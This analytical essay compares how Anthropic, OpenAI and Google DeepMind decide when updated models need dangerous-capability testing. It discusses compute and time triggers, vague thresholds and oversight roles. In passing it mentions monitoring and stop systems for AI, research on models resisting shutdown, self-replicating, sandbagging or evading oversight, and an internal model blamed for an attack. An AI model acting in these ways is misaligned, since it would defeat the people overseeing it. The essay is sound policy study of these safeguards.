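At 3x a year, improvements after training would take about 15 months to reach 4x on their own, so the six-month trigger comes well before that. But a model can also gain from pretraining in the same period. If it stays just under both of Anthropic's 2024 limits, its total growth could approach 4x from pretraining times 1.73x from six months of later improvements, or about 6.9x. That is more than the 6x safety buffer Anthropic aimed for in 2023. With a three-month interval, the total would be about 5.3x, which is within the buffer. Anthropic dropped the buffer in the same revision that lengthened the interval.

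A yearly average also doesn't show sudden gains. At 3x a year, a 5x gain like those Davidson and colleagues found for single techniques would take almost 18 months to accumulate, but a developer could get that gain as soon as it adopted the technique.

In 2024, Anthropic's staff estimated how likely Claude 3 Opus was to reach warning levels after three more months of better elicitation, without further pretraining. They put the chance at roughly 30% for autonomous replication, roughly 30% for at least one of the warning levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 5% for cyberattacks. If the chance is the same in each quarter, 30% over three months becomes 1 − 0.7², or 51%, over six.

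These forecasts concerned warning levels, which Anthropic set below the level of real danger. One forecaster cautioned that his estimates were very uncertain, partly because staff were still redesigning the warning levels, and that colleagues might have had the existing levels in mind. He also expected Anthropic to test early if it found a technique likely to take a model past a warning level. Even so, the forecasts show that staff thought three months of elicitation could matter, and Anthropic doubled the interval later that year.

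Under its current policy, Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, with evaluation results for every publicly deployed model. The policy doesn't specify how recent those results must be, and it sets no fixed interval for dangerous-capability tests. Its rule on separate analyses applies when Anthropic deploys a model, so if better scaffolding makes a model more capable after release, Anthropic may not have to publish a new analysis until the next Risk Report.

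## Anthropic's tests for a more capable model, 2024 to 2026

From October 2024 to February 2026, Anthropic used a preliminary assessment to decide whether a model needed a comprehensive one. Staff asked whether the model was "notably more capable" than the last model to undergo a comprehensive assessment. Versions 2.1 and 2.2 of Anthropic's policy describe this procedure in the same words.

Version 3.0 removed both steps. Anthropic now promises to publish a risk analysis when it releases a "significantly more capable" model.

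### The preliminary assessment

A model counted as "notably more capable" if it met either the 4x condition or the six-month condition. Anthropic applied this standard to existing models as well as new ones.

The Responsible Scaling Officer could add a round of tests when a model met neither condition, but the policy gave the officer no power to cancel a required round. Staff who measured growth of 4.2x had to test the model even if they felt sure it was harmless.

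For a model below the standard, "no further testing is necessary". Anthropic could then release a new model based on its tests of an older one, unless the officer intervened.

The reference was the last model to go through a comprehensive assessment, which might not be the most capable one. If Anthropic had fully tested a large model in January and a much smaller one in March, a literal reading of the rule would mean comparing the next large model with the small one. The new model would easily exceed 4x and need full tests, even if it barely improved on the January model. These tests would have taken Anthropic some extra time, but the rule erred towards testing.

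### What the comprehensive assessment had to show

Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold without surprising advances in widely accessible techniques. Anthropic counted a technique as widely accessible if a moderately resourced group could use it without confidential information or a lot of custom infrastructure. The case had four parts:

1. Staff had to map the most likely and most serious threats for each threshold: who might attack, by what route, what harm would follow, and which missing skill the model would have to supply. They also had to argue convincingly that they had not left out any threat that carried substantial risk.
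2. They had to design and run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. They also had to explain the results and check that a low score reflected the model's limits and not a flaw in the test.
3. They had to show that researchers with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's could not get sufficiently useful results out of the model. Since an attacker might steal the model or trick it into ignoring its safety training, staff had to test a version without that training.
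4. They had to forecast informally how much further training and better elicitation would raise the test results before the next comprehensive round.

The forecast was Anthropic's main reason for thinking that a successor could safely skip full tests. Suppose a model completes 30% of a set of weapons-related tasks, and staff think that 70% would be dangerous. If they expect scores to rise by 20 percentage points before the next round of tests, a successor below the "notably more capable" standard should reach about 50%, and it is reasonable to rely on the earlier result. If they expect a rise of 45 points, the successor could reach about 75%, and the earlier result is no longer enough. Anthropic called these forecasts an open research question and said it hoped to make them good enough to support decisions about risk.

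Anthropic's first policy used pre-set tests. Anthropic said it replaced them with this broader case because fixed tests could miss new risks or trigger warnings too early, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each set in advance. A broader case suits a fast-moving field better but is harder to mark as passed or failed.

Cyberattacks were a partial exception. Anthropic had listed them as a capability that needed investigation but had not set a threshold, so staff could not show that a model fell below one. The company promised to test for this capability either before or after deployment.

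### Who decided, and what happened in cases of doubt

Staff wrote up their findings in a Capability Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the model was far enough below the thresholds. Before deploying it, they had to share their decision and the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on its policy. Anthropic's target of about a month covered both the tests and the decision.

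If staff could not make the case, Anthropic had to act as though the model had passed the threshold. It would move to ASL-3, its stricter set of safeguards against misuse and theft, and check whether the model needed even stronger protection. The company expected there might be a long period when a model was not demonstrably close to a threshold but staff could not rule out the danger.

The burden of proof therefore differed between the two steps. Uncertainty led to stronger safeguards only in the comprehensive assessment, which a model skipped unless staff found a large enough change in the preliminary assessment or the officer intervened. If staff underestimated the change, the model could miss the full testing that might have led to those safeguards.

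If a model needed ASL-3 protection that wasn't ready and no temporary measure was adequate, Anthropic promised to withdraw the model from use or delete its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It thought it would rarely have to do this. Until the stricter security was in place, it would also pause the training of any model with comparable or greater capabilities, which it defined as having at least as much effective compute as the restricted model.

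### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic explained that capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Some of its models had clearly approached a threshold, but staff could not tell whether they had passed it. The company had introduced the safeguards anyway, including ASL-3 for some models in May 2025. But because it was unsure, it had a weak case for persuading governments and competitors to act.

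Anthropic's main example was biology. Its models now passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low. But good scores on quick tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

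This argument also applies to the preliminary assessment, although Anthropic did not apply it there. A quick test on which both models score near the maximum can't show how much better the new one is. If the old model scores 96% and the new one 98%, the difference could be a few lucky answers or a large improvement that the test is too easy to measure. The laboratory trials also show why a month was optimistic for a comprehensive assessment, at least in biology.

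The company's other reasons, which had little to do with when to test, were that governments had moved slowly on AI safety and that one company might be unable to provide some safeguards for very capable models. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described the highest level of security against theft as "currently not possible". Anthropic therefore separated what it planned to do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do.

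The announcement does not discuss the 4x rule or the six-month rule. In the new policy, Anthropic says it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. That is a good reason not to name the tests years ahead, but it does little to justify dropping the schedule, because a company can promise to test every six months and choose its methods at the time. The old effective compute measure also had problems, but a calendar rule doesn't depend on it.

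The rewrite also ended the fixed sequence of safeguards, restrictions and pauses that followed if Anthropic could not rule out danger. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still judge whether the assessment is adequate and what should happen next. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised to delay development only in certain situations that depend on what its competitors are doing. In version 3.1, it added that it remained free to pause in other cases.

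### Whether the policy still sets a date for tests

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy sets a timetable for publishing Risk Reports but not for running tests. Two passages come close to setting a date for tests. In one, Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations. In the other, it promises to include evaluation results in each Risk Report.

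The promise about Risk Reports creates an indirect deadline, because Anthropic must have results for a public model by the time it publishes the first Risk Report that covers that model. Since version 3.4, a report covers models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic publishes reports on 1 March and 1 September, and the first covers models as of 30 January, a model released on 31 January would first have to appear in the September report, seven months after its release. Under version 3.0, a report covered every model that was public on the day the report was published, so the longest wait was about six months.

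This is broader than the old procedure in one respect. Under the 2.x policies, a model that was not "notably more capable" needed no full tests until the six months ran out or a successor replaced it. Now every public model needs some evaluation results in a Risk Report, but Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together and does not define how thorough the evaluations must be.

So Anthropic's policy now covers more models, but the company promises less about when it will test them. A testing deadline months after release is of little use for deciding whether to release a model. Anthropic may well keep a stricter schedule internally. For example, the contents list of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a review process before internal deployment. But Anthropic can more easily change a practice that is not in the policy, and can do so without recording the change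 in the policy's changelog.

### How the reference models changed

Anthropic promises an analysis outside its regular Risk Reports, called an off-cycle update, when it releases a model that is enough of an advance. Its changelog lists a change to the wording on these updates in version 3.3 but none in versions 3.2 or 3.4, so the current wording probably dates from May 2026.

| Part of the rule | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.1, April 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 (probably the same in 3.3) |
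|---|---|---|---|
| Size of change | "significantly more capable" | Same | Same |
| Who decides | Anthropic | Same | Same |
| Reference models for a public release | Those in the most recent Risk Report | Same | All those whose relevant risks Anthropic has analysed in public |
| What Anthropic publishes | A discussion of how the model affects the Risk Report's analysis | Same | An analysis of the model's relevant risks |
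| Reference models for internal use | Anthropic's public models | Those in a prior Risk Report | All those whose relevant risks Anthropic has analysed in public |

In version 3.0, Anthropic compared a new model with "any of the models" in the latest Risk Report. Most readers would take this to mean that the new model had to be more capable than all of them, though it could mean more capable than at least one. Anthropic removed the ambiguity in version 3.4 by writing "all models".

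The larger change is that analysing a model's risks in a system card, the document Anthropic publishes with a new model, is now enough to add that model to the reference group. Suppose a Risk Report in March covers model A. In April, Anthropic releases model B, which is significantly more capable, and analyses its risks in a system card. In June, it releases model C, which is slightly better than B. Under version 3.0, Anthropic must publish another discussion because C is still far ahead of A. Under version 3.4, Anthropic also compares C with B, so it doesn't have to publish another discussion until the next Risk Report.

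If "any" meant "all" in the earlier versions, the new rule applies to the same releases or fewer, because Anthropic has added models to the reference group without removing any. This could be sensible because readers who have a recent analysis of B may learn little from another on C, and the staff who would write it could do more useful work.

The change is also harder to abuse through small updates than it looks, because a model joins the reference group only once Anthropic has publicly analysed its risks. If the company released ten slightly better models in a row and analysed none of them, it would have to compare the tenth with the last model it had analysed, so the gains from all ten would count. If it analysed each one, it could avoid the trigger every time, but it would have published ten analyses. The weakness is that a few paragraphs in a system card might count as an analysis and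 so raise the threshold for the next model.

The policy's wording leaves another gap because it joins three areas of risk with "or": chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. On a literal reading, a model belongs to the reference group once Anthropic has analysed any one of these risks. Suppose Anthropic publishes an analysis of how a powerful internal model might sabotage the company's research, then releases a public model of similar ability. Because the public model is not significantly more capable than the internal one, the rule does not require a separate analysis, even if Anthropic has never published one on how members of the public could use a model this strong to make weapons. Anthropic probably didn't intend this, and could fix it by requiring an analysis of each risk that matters for the release.

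The August Risk Report has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report. Its headings cover the thresholds for automated research and novel weapons, coverage dates, redactions, and governance and review. No heading mentions the off-cycle rule, though the one on governance and review could include it.

In November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy ahead of its stock market listing. Techkoll, a Swedish technology site, labels the article as written by AI, so it is weak evidence for the details. Activating part of a policy is also different from revising it, so the report more likely concerns a capability threshold than a new rule on when to test.

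### Whether anyone can check "significantly"

Zach Stein-Perlman complained that the word "routinely" in the 2024 policy was too vague, and his complaint applies even more to "significantly". If Anthropic releases a model that scores ten points higher on a range of tests and publishes no separate analysis, an outsider can't show that it broke its promise, because the policy doesn't define whether a ten-point increase is significant.

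The new rule also does not specify what the model has to be better at. It refers only to a model being more capable, whereas Anthropic's 2.x policies tied the measure to areas relevant to the thresholds. It is therefore unclear whether a model that had improved greatly in virology but hardly at all in anything else would count.

The rule also depends on a decision that Anthropic has not promised to make, because it applies to a model "that we determine" is significantly more capable. Under the old policy, the company committed to preliminary assessments. Now, if nobody compares the new model with earlier ones, the condition isn't met. It would be surprising if Anthropic released a major model without making the comparison, but the policy allows this on a literal reading.

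Outsiders could not easily check the 4x rule either, but it was useful inside the company because an employee who saw a measurement of 4.3x and no comprehensive assessment could report a clear breach. Now an employee can report only an opinion that a new model is significantly better than the last, and under version 3.4 the Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation".

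Anthropic has some checks on that officer. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, including to an executive who does not answer to the officer. About once a year, an outside reviewer assesses whether the company has followed its main procedures. Because this review focuses on procedure, it may not test whether "not significantly more capable" was the correct judgment. The policy's rules on external review concern Risk Reports, so a decision not to publish a separate analysis could go unexamined until the next report or never be examined.

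By removing the numerical thresholds, Anthropic gained the freedom not to test when a threshold would have required it. Judgment can also pick up dangers that a threshold misses, but the 2.x policies already let the Responsible Scaling Officer order extra tests, so Anthropic did not need to remove the thresholds to allow this.

Anthropic partly accepts this objection, admitting that its flexible approach "creates a challenge" because developers may disagree about what good risk assessment looks like. It would prefer third parties to decide which developers must provide risk analyses and whether those analyses are adequate. It suggests that standards bodies or auditors could do some of this work voluntarily until governments set up such a system. This would help with judging existing analyses, but less with releases that Anthropic had decided didn't require one, unless the third party could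 review that decision too.

Anthropic could make its rule easier to check without returning to the 4x threshold. With each release, it could name the reference models, publish the comparison and state whether it found the difference significant, even if it did not. Readers might still disagree with the decision, but they could see what it was and, after several releases, whether the company was applying "significant" consistently.

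Anthropic has clarified vague wording in its policy before. In April 2026, it explained that readers had found its threshold for automated research ambiguous because "doubling the rate of progress" could refer to AI capabilities or to researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 specified that the phrase referred to AI capabilities. In July, Anthropic revised the threshold again and acknowledged that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize". "Significantly more capable" may be just as difficult to define, but Anthropic has published five versions of the policy since February 2026 without defining it.

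## OpenAI's test for which deployments need evaluation

Anthropic's 2.x policies tied testing to how much a model had changed since the last full assessment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 looks mainly at how close a model might be to a dangerous level of capability. OpenAI applies the framework to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold", if that threshold is one "whose corresponding risks are not addressed by an existing Safeguards Report". In a Safeguards Report, staff list the ways a deployment could cause severe harm, describe the protection against each, and judge how much risk remains.

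OpenAI sets a High and a Critical threshold for each of three risks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. The test applies once a model comes close to a threshold, however little the latest update changed, so it also covers small updates that add up.

The condition about Safeguards Reports narrows the test. If OpenAI already has a good report for models at the High level in biology, the general test does not apply to an update that is somewhat better at biology but has no realistic chance of reaching any other threshold. This saves effort and is reasonable if the old safeguards still work, but each new report removes some later models from the general test.

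OpenAI's four examples of covered deployments fill part of that gap:

1. Every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally, such as its reasoning models o1 and o3.
2. Any agentic system, meaning one that carries out tasks over many steps, that represents a "substantial increase in the capability frontier". This includes significant agents that only OpenAI's own staff use.
3. Any significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, if the change means that the model's existing reports no longer reasonably apply.
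4. Incremental updates or distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

The third example can require new tests of a model that has not changed. If OpenAI runs a model on its own servers, it can watch for misuse and block users. It loses both protections if it releases the model's weights, and outsiders can then fine-tune the model. A rule based only on growth in effective compute would not trigger these tests.

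OpenAI does not define "frontier model" in the framework, so it is unclear how much the first example adds. A cheaper model that is less capable than the company's best might not count as one.

The word "unexpectedly" in the fourth example is odd, because an update can be just as dangerous when staff expected the improvement. The general test would still cover an expected improvement if the update came near a threshold. A harder problem is that staff can't tell whether an improvement is unexpected until they measure it, and OpenAI does not specify what checks a seemingly minor update gets. It may run automated tests on every update, but the framework requires them only for covered models.

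OpenAI adds in a footnote that models it distils, fine-tunes or quantises from one it has already found to be below the High level will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe their capability has risen significantly. Quantising a model means storing its weights less precisely so that it costs less to run, which is unlikely to make it more dangerous. But advances in reasoning can now improve a model without a major training run, so a fine-tuned model could become much more capable and still fall under the footnote. The exemption is therefore safe only if somebody looks for signs of such an improvement.

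### No number survives from the beta

OpenAI dropped the beta's 2x rule in Version 2 of the framework, which contains no compute multiple and no fixed interval between tests. The framework's list of twelve key changes includes giving safety drills a lower priority but not the removal of the 2x rule.

The remaining numbers describe danger and help OpenAI interpret test results, but they do not determine when it tests. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model can reach the Critical level for self-improvement by speeding up research enough that a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

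The beta's promise to catch "any non-trivial capability change" was also broader than version 2's test. A model that goes from useless to mediocre at planning cyberattacks has changed in a non-trivial way, but it may have no plausible chance of reaching the High level. OpenAI would have had to test that model under the beta, but under version 2 it has to do so only if the model fits one of the four examples. Skipping the test is unlikely to cause harm directly, but the results would have helped staff see how fast the capability was growing.

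Version 2 also does little to cover improvements that other people make after a release. OpenAI treats the result of any single elicitation attempt as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it promises to follow new techniques and reassess its evaluations "as needed". But the coverage test applies only to new or updated deployments. If outside programmers publish scaffolding that makes a year-old model much better at hacking, OpenAI has deployed nothing new, so the test doesn't require it to evaluate the model again.

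### How automated tests lead to expert studies

Before deployment, OpenAI runs every covered model through Scalable Evaluations, which are automated tests of skills that roughly track a dangerous capability. For each test, OpenAI chooses an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score which suggests that the model may have reached a capability threshold. Staff run the tests with the best scaffolding available, on a version of the model that almost never refuses. They send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI who oversee the framework.

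The group can decide that the model has crossed a capability threshold and recommend safeguards. If the scores stayed below the indicative thresholds, it can conclude that the model is below the High level and recommend no further action. It can also ask for a "deep dive", which might involve experts trying to get dangerous help from the model, a laboratory study, or tests by an outside organisation.

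OpenAI therefore does not have to run an expert study after a high score. The group can accept the score and go straight to safeguards, which is more cautious and may be quicker. Anthropic's old procedure was stricter here because it required a comprehensive assessment of any model that met the 4x condition. But Anthropic's first step measured only how much a model had changed, while OpenAI's automated tests check for dangerous skills directly.

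Because low scores can end the process, the tests must miss few models that are above a threshold. OpenAI wants them to have high precision (few false alarms) and high recall (few misses), but it gives no target for either. Suppose five models are above a threshold, and the tests flag eight models, including four of those five. Precision is 4/8, or 50%, and recall is 4/5, or 80%. Experts would spend some time on the four false alarms, while the missed model could go on sale without expert review or the safeguards it needs. OpenAI could discover such a miss in one of its periodic deep dives, but it doesn't commit to an interval for them.

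OpenAI's 2026 assessment of Astra shows why the expert studies matter. OpenAI reported that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. That score didn't settle whether Astra had reached the Critical level, which can depend on finding unknown flaws. Staff were also concerned that the benchmark's material may have appeared in Astra's training data, a problem known as contamination, so they built a new benchmark from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Experts then tried Astra on a hardened browser and operating system. Astra found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks, one of which escaped the browser's protective sandbox. OpenAI based its conclusion on all of this evidence.

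### Who decides that a deployment is covered

If it is unclear whether the framework applies to a model, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision. Its chair makes final decisions for the group when needed. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, appoints the chair and the members, who serve one-year terms. Leadership can also make decisions without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them.

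OpenAI does not specify who decides whether a case is unclear. If the people preparing an update consider it obviously minor, the group may never hear about it. Employees can report suspected breaches of the framework and ask for a summary of a model's test results, but there will be no results if nobody tested the model.

### What critics objected to

Zach Stein-Perlman thought version 2 was structured more sensibly than the beta and explained more clearly how tests and safeguards fit together. But he argued in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards give no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

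The text mostly supports him. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but does not define how much is sufficient. It promises to set an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, so staff should at least have a standard to meet, but OpenAI can choose that standard for each deployment. "Plausible chance" is similarly vague. If staff think an update has a 3% chance of reaching the High level in biology, the framework's wording allows one reader to call that plausible and another to call it remote.

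Stein-Perlman was also moderately worried about the capability thresholds, especially the one for cyberattacks. The thresholds affect which models are tested, because OpenAI's general rule requires testing only for models that could plausibly reach them. If a threshold is set too high, safeguards come late and fewer models have to be tested under that rule.

The beta framework included persuasion as a category, with a Critical level for content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief. OpenAI removed the category, explaining that many persuasion risks need a response from society as a whole and do not fit its criteria. Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the removal in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He agreed that society has to respond too, but did not think this let OpenAI "off the hook".

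OpenAI's explanation for leaving out persuasion looks incomplete under its own criteria. To track a capability closely, OpenAI requires the risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It does not specify which of these criteria persuasion fails. It also keeps a second list, called Research Categories, for capabilities that fail the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm, so failing them does not justify leaving persuasion off both lists. Since version 2 has no threshold for persuasion, an increase in a model's persuasiveness, however large, would not by itself make an update meet the coverage test.

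The Research Categories include a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, and its ability to underperform deliberately on tests. OpenAI promises further research on these categories but sets no High or Critical level for them, so progress in them alone would not bring a model under the general test either.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 for California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act's code of practice. The framework applies to models that meet the legal definitions, which depend on training compute. OpenAI notes that the Preparedness Framework does not depend on training compute.

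The legal definitions and the Preparedness Framework can therefore cover different models. A model trained with enough compute meets the legal definitions even if it is far from having a dangerous capability. A small model distilled from a much larger one might be dangerous but fall below the legal compute threshold, in which case only the Preparedness Framework would apply.

| | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
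|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Deployments with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't address | Models that meet legal definitions based on compute |
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Change that matters | A new or updated deployment that might reach a threshold | A material change in a model's capabilities or risk since its last report |
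| What follows | Automated tests, then review by the Safety Advisory Group | A risk assessment and an updated report, with lighter tests as an option |
| Calendar rule | None | A decision every six months on whether to update the report |

The tests before a release are much the same under both frameworks. Like the older framework, the newer one starts with automated evaluations and adds expert evidence. It has three risk tiers. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the upper two repeat the older framework's High and Critical levels almost word for word.

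The larger difference concerns models that OpenAI has already released. For models subject to the EU AI Act, OpenAI promises to update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". It could have to do so, for example, after further training changes the model's capabilities, after it builds the model into a product that makes it riskier, or after a serious incident. OpenAI must complete a risk assessment before updating the report.

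OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if it considers the model similarly safe or safer under the EU code. The exception for planned releases is risky because releases can be delayed, as parts of Astra's were in August 2026. If OpenAI skipped an update because it expected to release a successor in three weeks, and the release then took four months, the framework would not explicitly require it to write the skipped update.

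OpenAI also says that it "may from time to time" run "light touch evaluations" when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. These are the closest thing in either framework to a test designed for small updates. But they are optional, so OpenAI could decide that a model has not materially changed without having tested it recently.

The new framework partly addresses Mowshowitz's objection by listing harmful manipulation as a risk. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing before release. It sets no tiers for the risk, so a more persuasive model still has no capability threshold to reach.

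### The rewrite announced in August 2026

According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework and presented its new safety measures as part of a broader tightening of standards, not just a reaction to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's written announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), was vaguer, promising to "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment. It gave no date and no new test for which deployments need evaluation.

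OpenAI wrote in version 2 of its framework, dated April 2025, that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. It was still using that version on 1 September 2026, when it placed Astra at that level.

The August announcement added a new trigger for monitoring, not evaluation. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools "for models of Sol capability or higher". The fixed reference model is GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Before the attack, the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work.

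A fixed reference is simpler than one that changes with each release, but staff still have to judge whether a new model is as capable as Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model "comparable in scale" to Sol. Models of similar scale can differ in capability, and OpenAI had underestimated what this one could do. If it makes the same mistake again, it could leave a model as capable as Sol outside the new rule.

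OpenAI's later proposals rely less on judging capability. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured and evidence-backed argument about the risks. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify these practices.

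OpenAI put a related rule into effect in November with Control Room, a system that can stop any research task within 35 seconds. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that every task in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. Staff can usually tell more easily whether a model is acting as an agent than whether it has become significantly more capable. But approving a safety case is different from testing for dangerous capabilities, and the article does not describe what evidence a case must contain.

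Also in November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a return to numerical limits. He wants developers to agree on limits based partly on perplexity, and not to cross one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough (*OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, 2026). The logarithm of perplexity is cross-entropy loss, which Anthropic suggested in 2023 for tracking effective compute.

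Pachocki published OpenAI's log-perplexity figures, which staff measured on a fixed sample of company code that was not in the models' training data. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. Models below 0.80 showed sharp gains in cybersecurity and mathematics, and at around 0.76 they began to consistently solve long-standing open mathematical problems. These differences are small, so a limit based on log-perplexity would need precise measurement. Developers' scores are also hard to compare because they train on different data and divide text into pieces differently. Perplexity may also miss improvements from later training in reasoning.

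Pachocki proposed using log-perplexity to limit development, but a developer could also use it to schedule tests, for example by testing again whenever it fell by 0.02. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*. It does not appear to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by then, so "plausible chance" would still be its test for deciding which deployments to evaluate.

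## Google DeepMind's test for a material change in capability

When Google DeepMind updates a model, it now considers both how much the model has changed, as Anthropic used to, and how close the model may be to becoming dangerous, as OpenAI does. Staff judge whether the update has made the model materially more capable, and whether the improvement could undermine their reasons for accepting the model's risks. They have to repeat the full dangerous-capability tests only if both are true.

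### How words replaced the numbers

In version 2.0 of its framework, dated 4 February 2025, Google DeepMind dropped its 2024 targets of evaluating models after every 6x rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Google wrote instead that it intended to "evaluate our most powerful frontier models regularly" and to test any of them that might show "an exceptional increase in capabilities over previous models". It gave no interval for "regularly". Because "exceptional" is a high bar, a model that had improved a lot, but no more than new models usually do, could wait for the next regular round.

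In version 3.0 of its framework, dated 22 September 2025, Google committed to a risk assessment for the first external deployment of each new frontier model. It would repeat the assessment if a later version of the model had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". This was a stronger promise than the earlier wording, which set the higher bar of "exceptional" and stated only an intention to act. The commitment applied until Google retired the model or deployed a more capable one.

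Google added a condition in version 3.1 of its framework, dated 17 April 2026. A later version of a model now needs a full assessment only if it is materially more capable and Google believes that the gain "could materially undermine the justification" for accepting the model's risks. In version 3.0, Google cited the weakened justification only to explain why a material gain called for a new assessment. Under version 3.1, a model can improve materially and still not need a full assessment.

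Version 3.0 already let staff skip any step "where a previous risk assessment is still appropriate", so the change is smaller than it looks. But version 3.0 still required them to begin a new assessment, and now they can decide that none is due.

Google's changelog for version 3.1 mentions only "more detail on our risk management process". The company's equally brief note on the update, added to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), doesn't mention the extra condition either. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI's team does mention the new check on updated models, and welcomes the clearer account of when Google reassesses them.

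Rijo (2026) reported in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that version 3.1 was still the newest edition on Google DeepMind's list on 23 September 2026. Extracts quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* suggest that Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, a newer flagship model, uses the thresholds introduced in version 3.1.

### From a new version to a full assessment

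Google's full set of tests, the critical capability assessment, measures how close a model is to two kinds of threshold. Critical Capability Levels mark abilities that could lead to severe harm. Tracked Capability Levels, new in version 3.1 of the framework, mark abilities that could lead to "significant but not severe" harm. Google has set one tracked level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and another for a model's ability to understand its situation and evade oversight.

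The process for deciding when to run these tests has five steps:

1. Before the first external deployment of a new frontier model, staff run a critical capability assessment, however little the model improves on its predecessor. Google may make an exception for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. The people responsible must then find the remaining risk acceptable even if the model has reached a threshold.
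2. After a post-training run, which includes the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining, staff carry out a material capability change assessment on various checkpoints. They consider each checkpoint's provenance, its size, its modality (whether it handles text, images or sound, for example) and its scores on general benchmarks. They compare it with the last checkpoint that had a full assessment, so small gains from successive updates add up.
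3. Staff may also run light versions of their early warning evaluations, which test for dangerous capabilities directly, to confirm that the model is still below the thresholds.
4. They decide whether the gain is material and whether it could undermine the earlier justification. If so, the new version needs a full critical capability assessment.
5. In that assessment, staff run the complete early warning evaluations. They give the model suitable scaffolding and computing power, and may also draw on outside tests and on what they have learned from monitoring released models.

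Each kind of information in the second step can reveal something the others miss. For example, an update that lets a model interpret video might also let it correct someone's laboratory technique, which no text benchmark would show.

Google promises to assess a new frontier model "prior to" its first external deployment. For later versions, it promises only to determine whether an assessment is required, and it sets no deadline for completing a full one. It presumably intends to finish before release in both cases, since the results would otherwise come too late to affect the release decision.

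### When two versions count as the same model

Google treats two versions as the same model if their base capabilities "stem primarily from the same foundational training run". It does not define a foundational training run, but the phrase most naturally means pretraining. A version from the same run as an assessed model goes through the material change test, while a frontier model from a new run automatically gets a full assessment.

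Version 3.1 can require more testing than a compute target would. If Google trained a new flagship model from scratch with 1.5 times the effective compute of the last one, the 2024 target would not have required any tests, but version 3.1 would require a full assessment before the model's first release.

The rule requires less testing when the improvement comes after pretraining, although such an update can be a larger advance than a new model. Google could produce several releases from one foundational run, each with more reinforcement learning than the last, and none after the first would automatically get the full tests, even if it had a new version number.

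The word "primarily" leaves some cases unclear. A distilled model has its own training run but gets its skills from a larger model, and Google does not specify which of these counts. The automatic assessment covers only frontier models, whose general capabilities approach or exceed those of Google's other models. For the rest, Google says it "may" apply the material change test.

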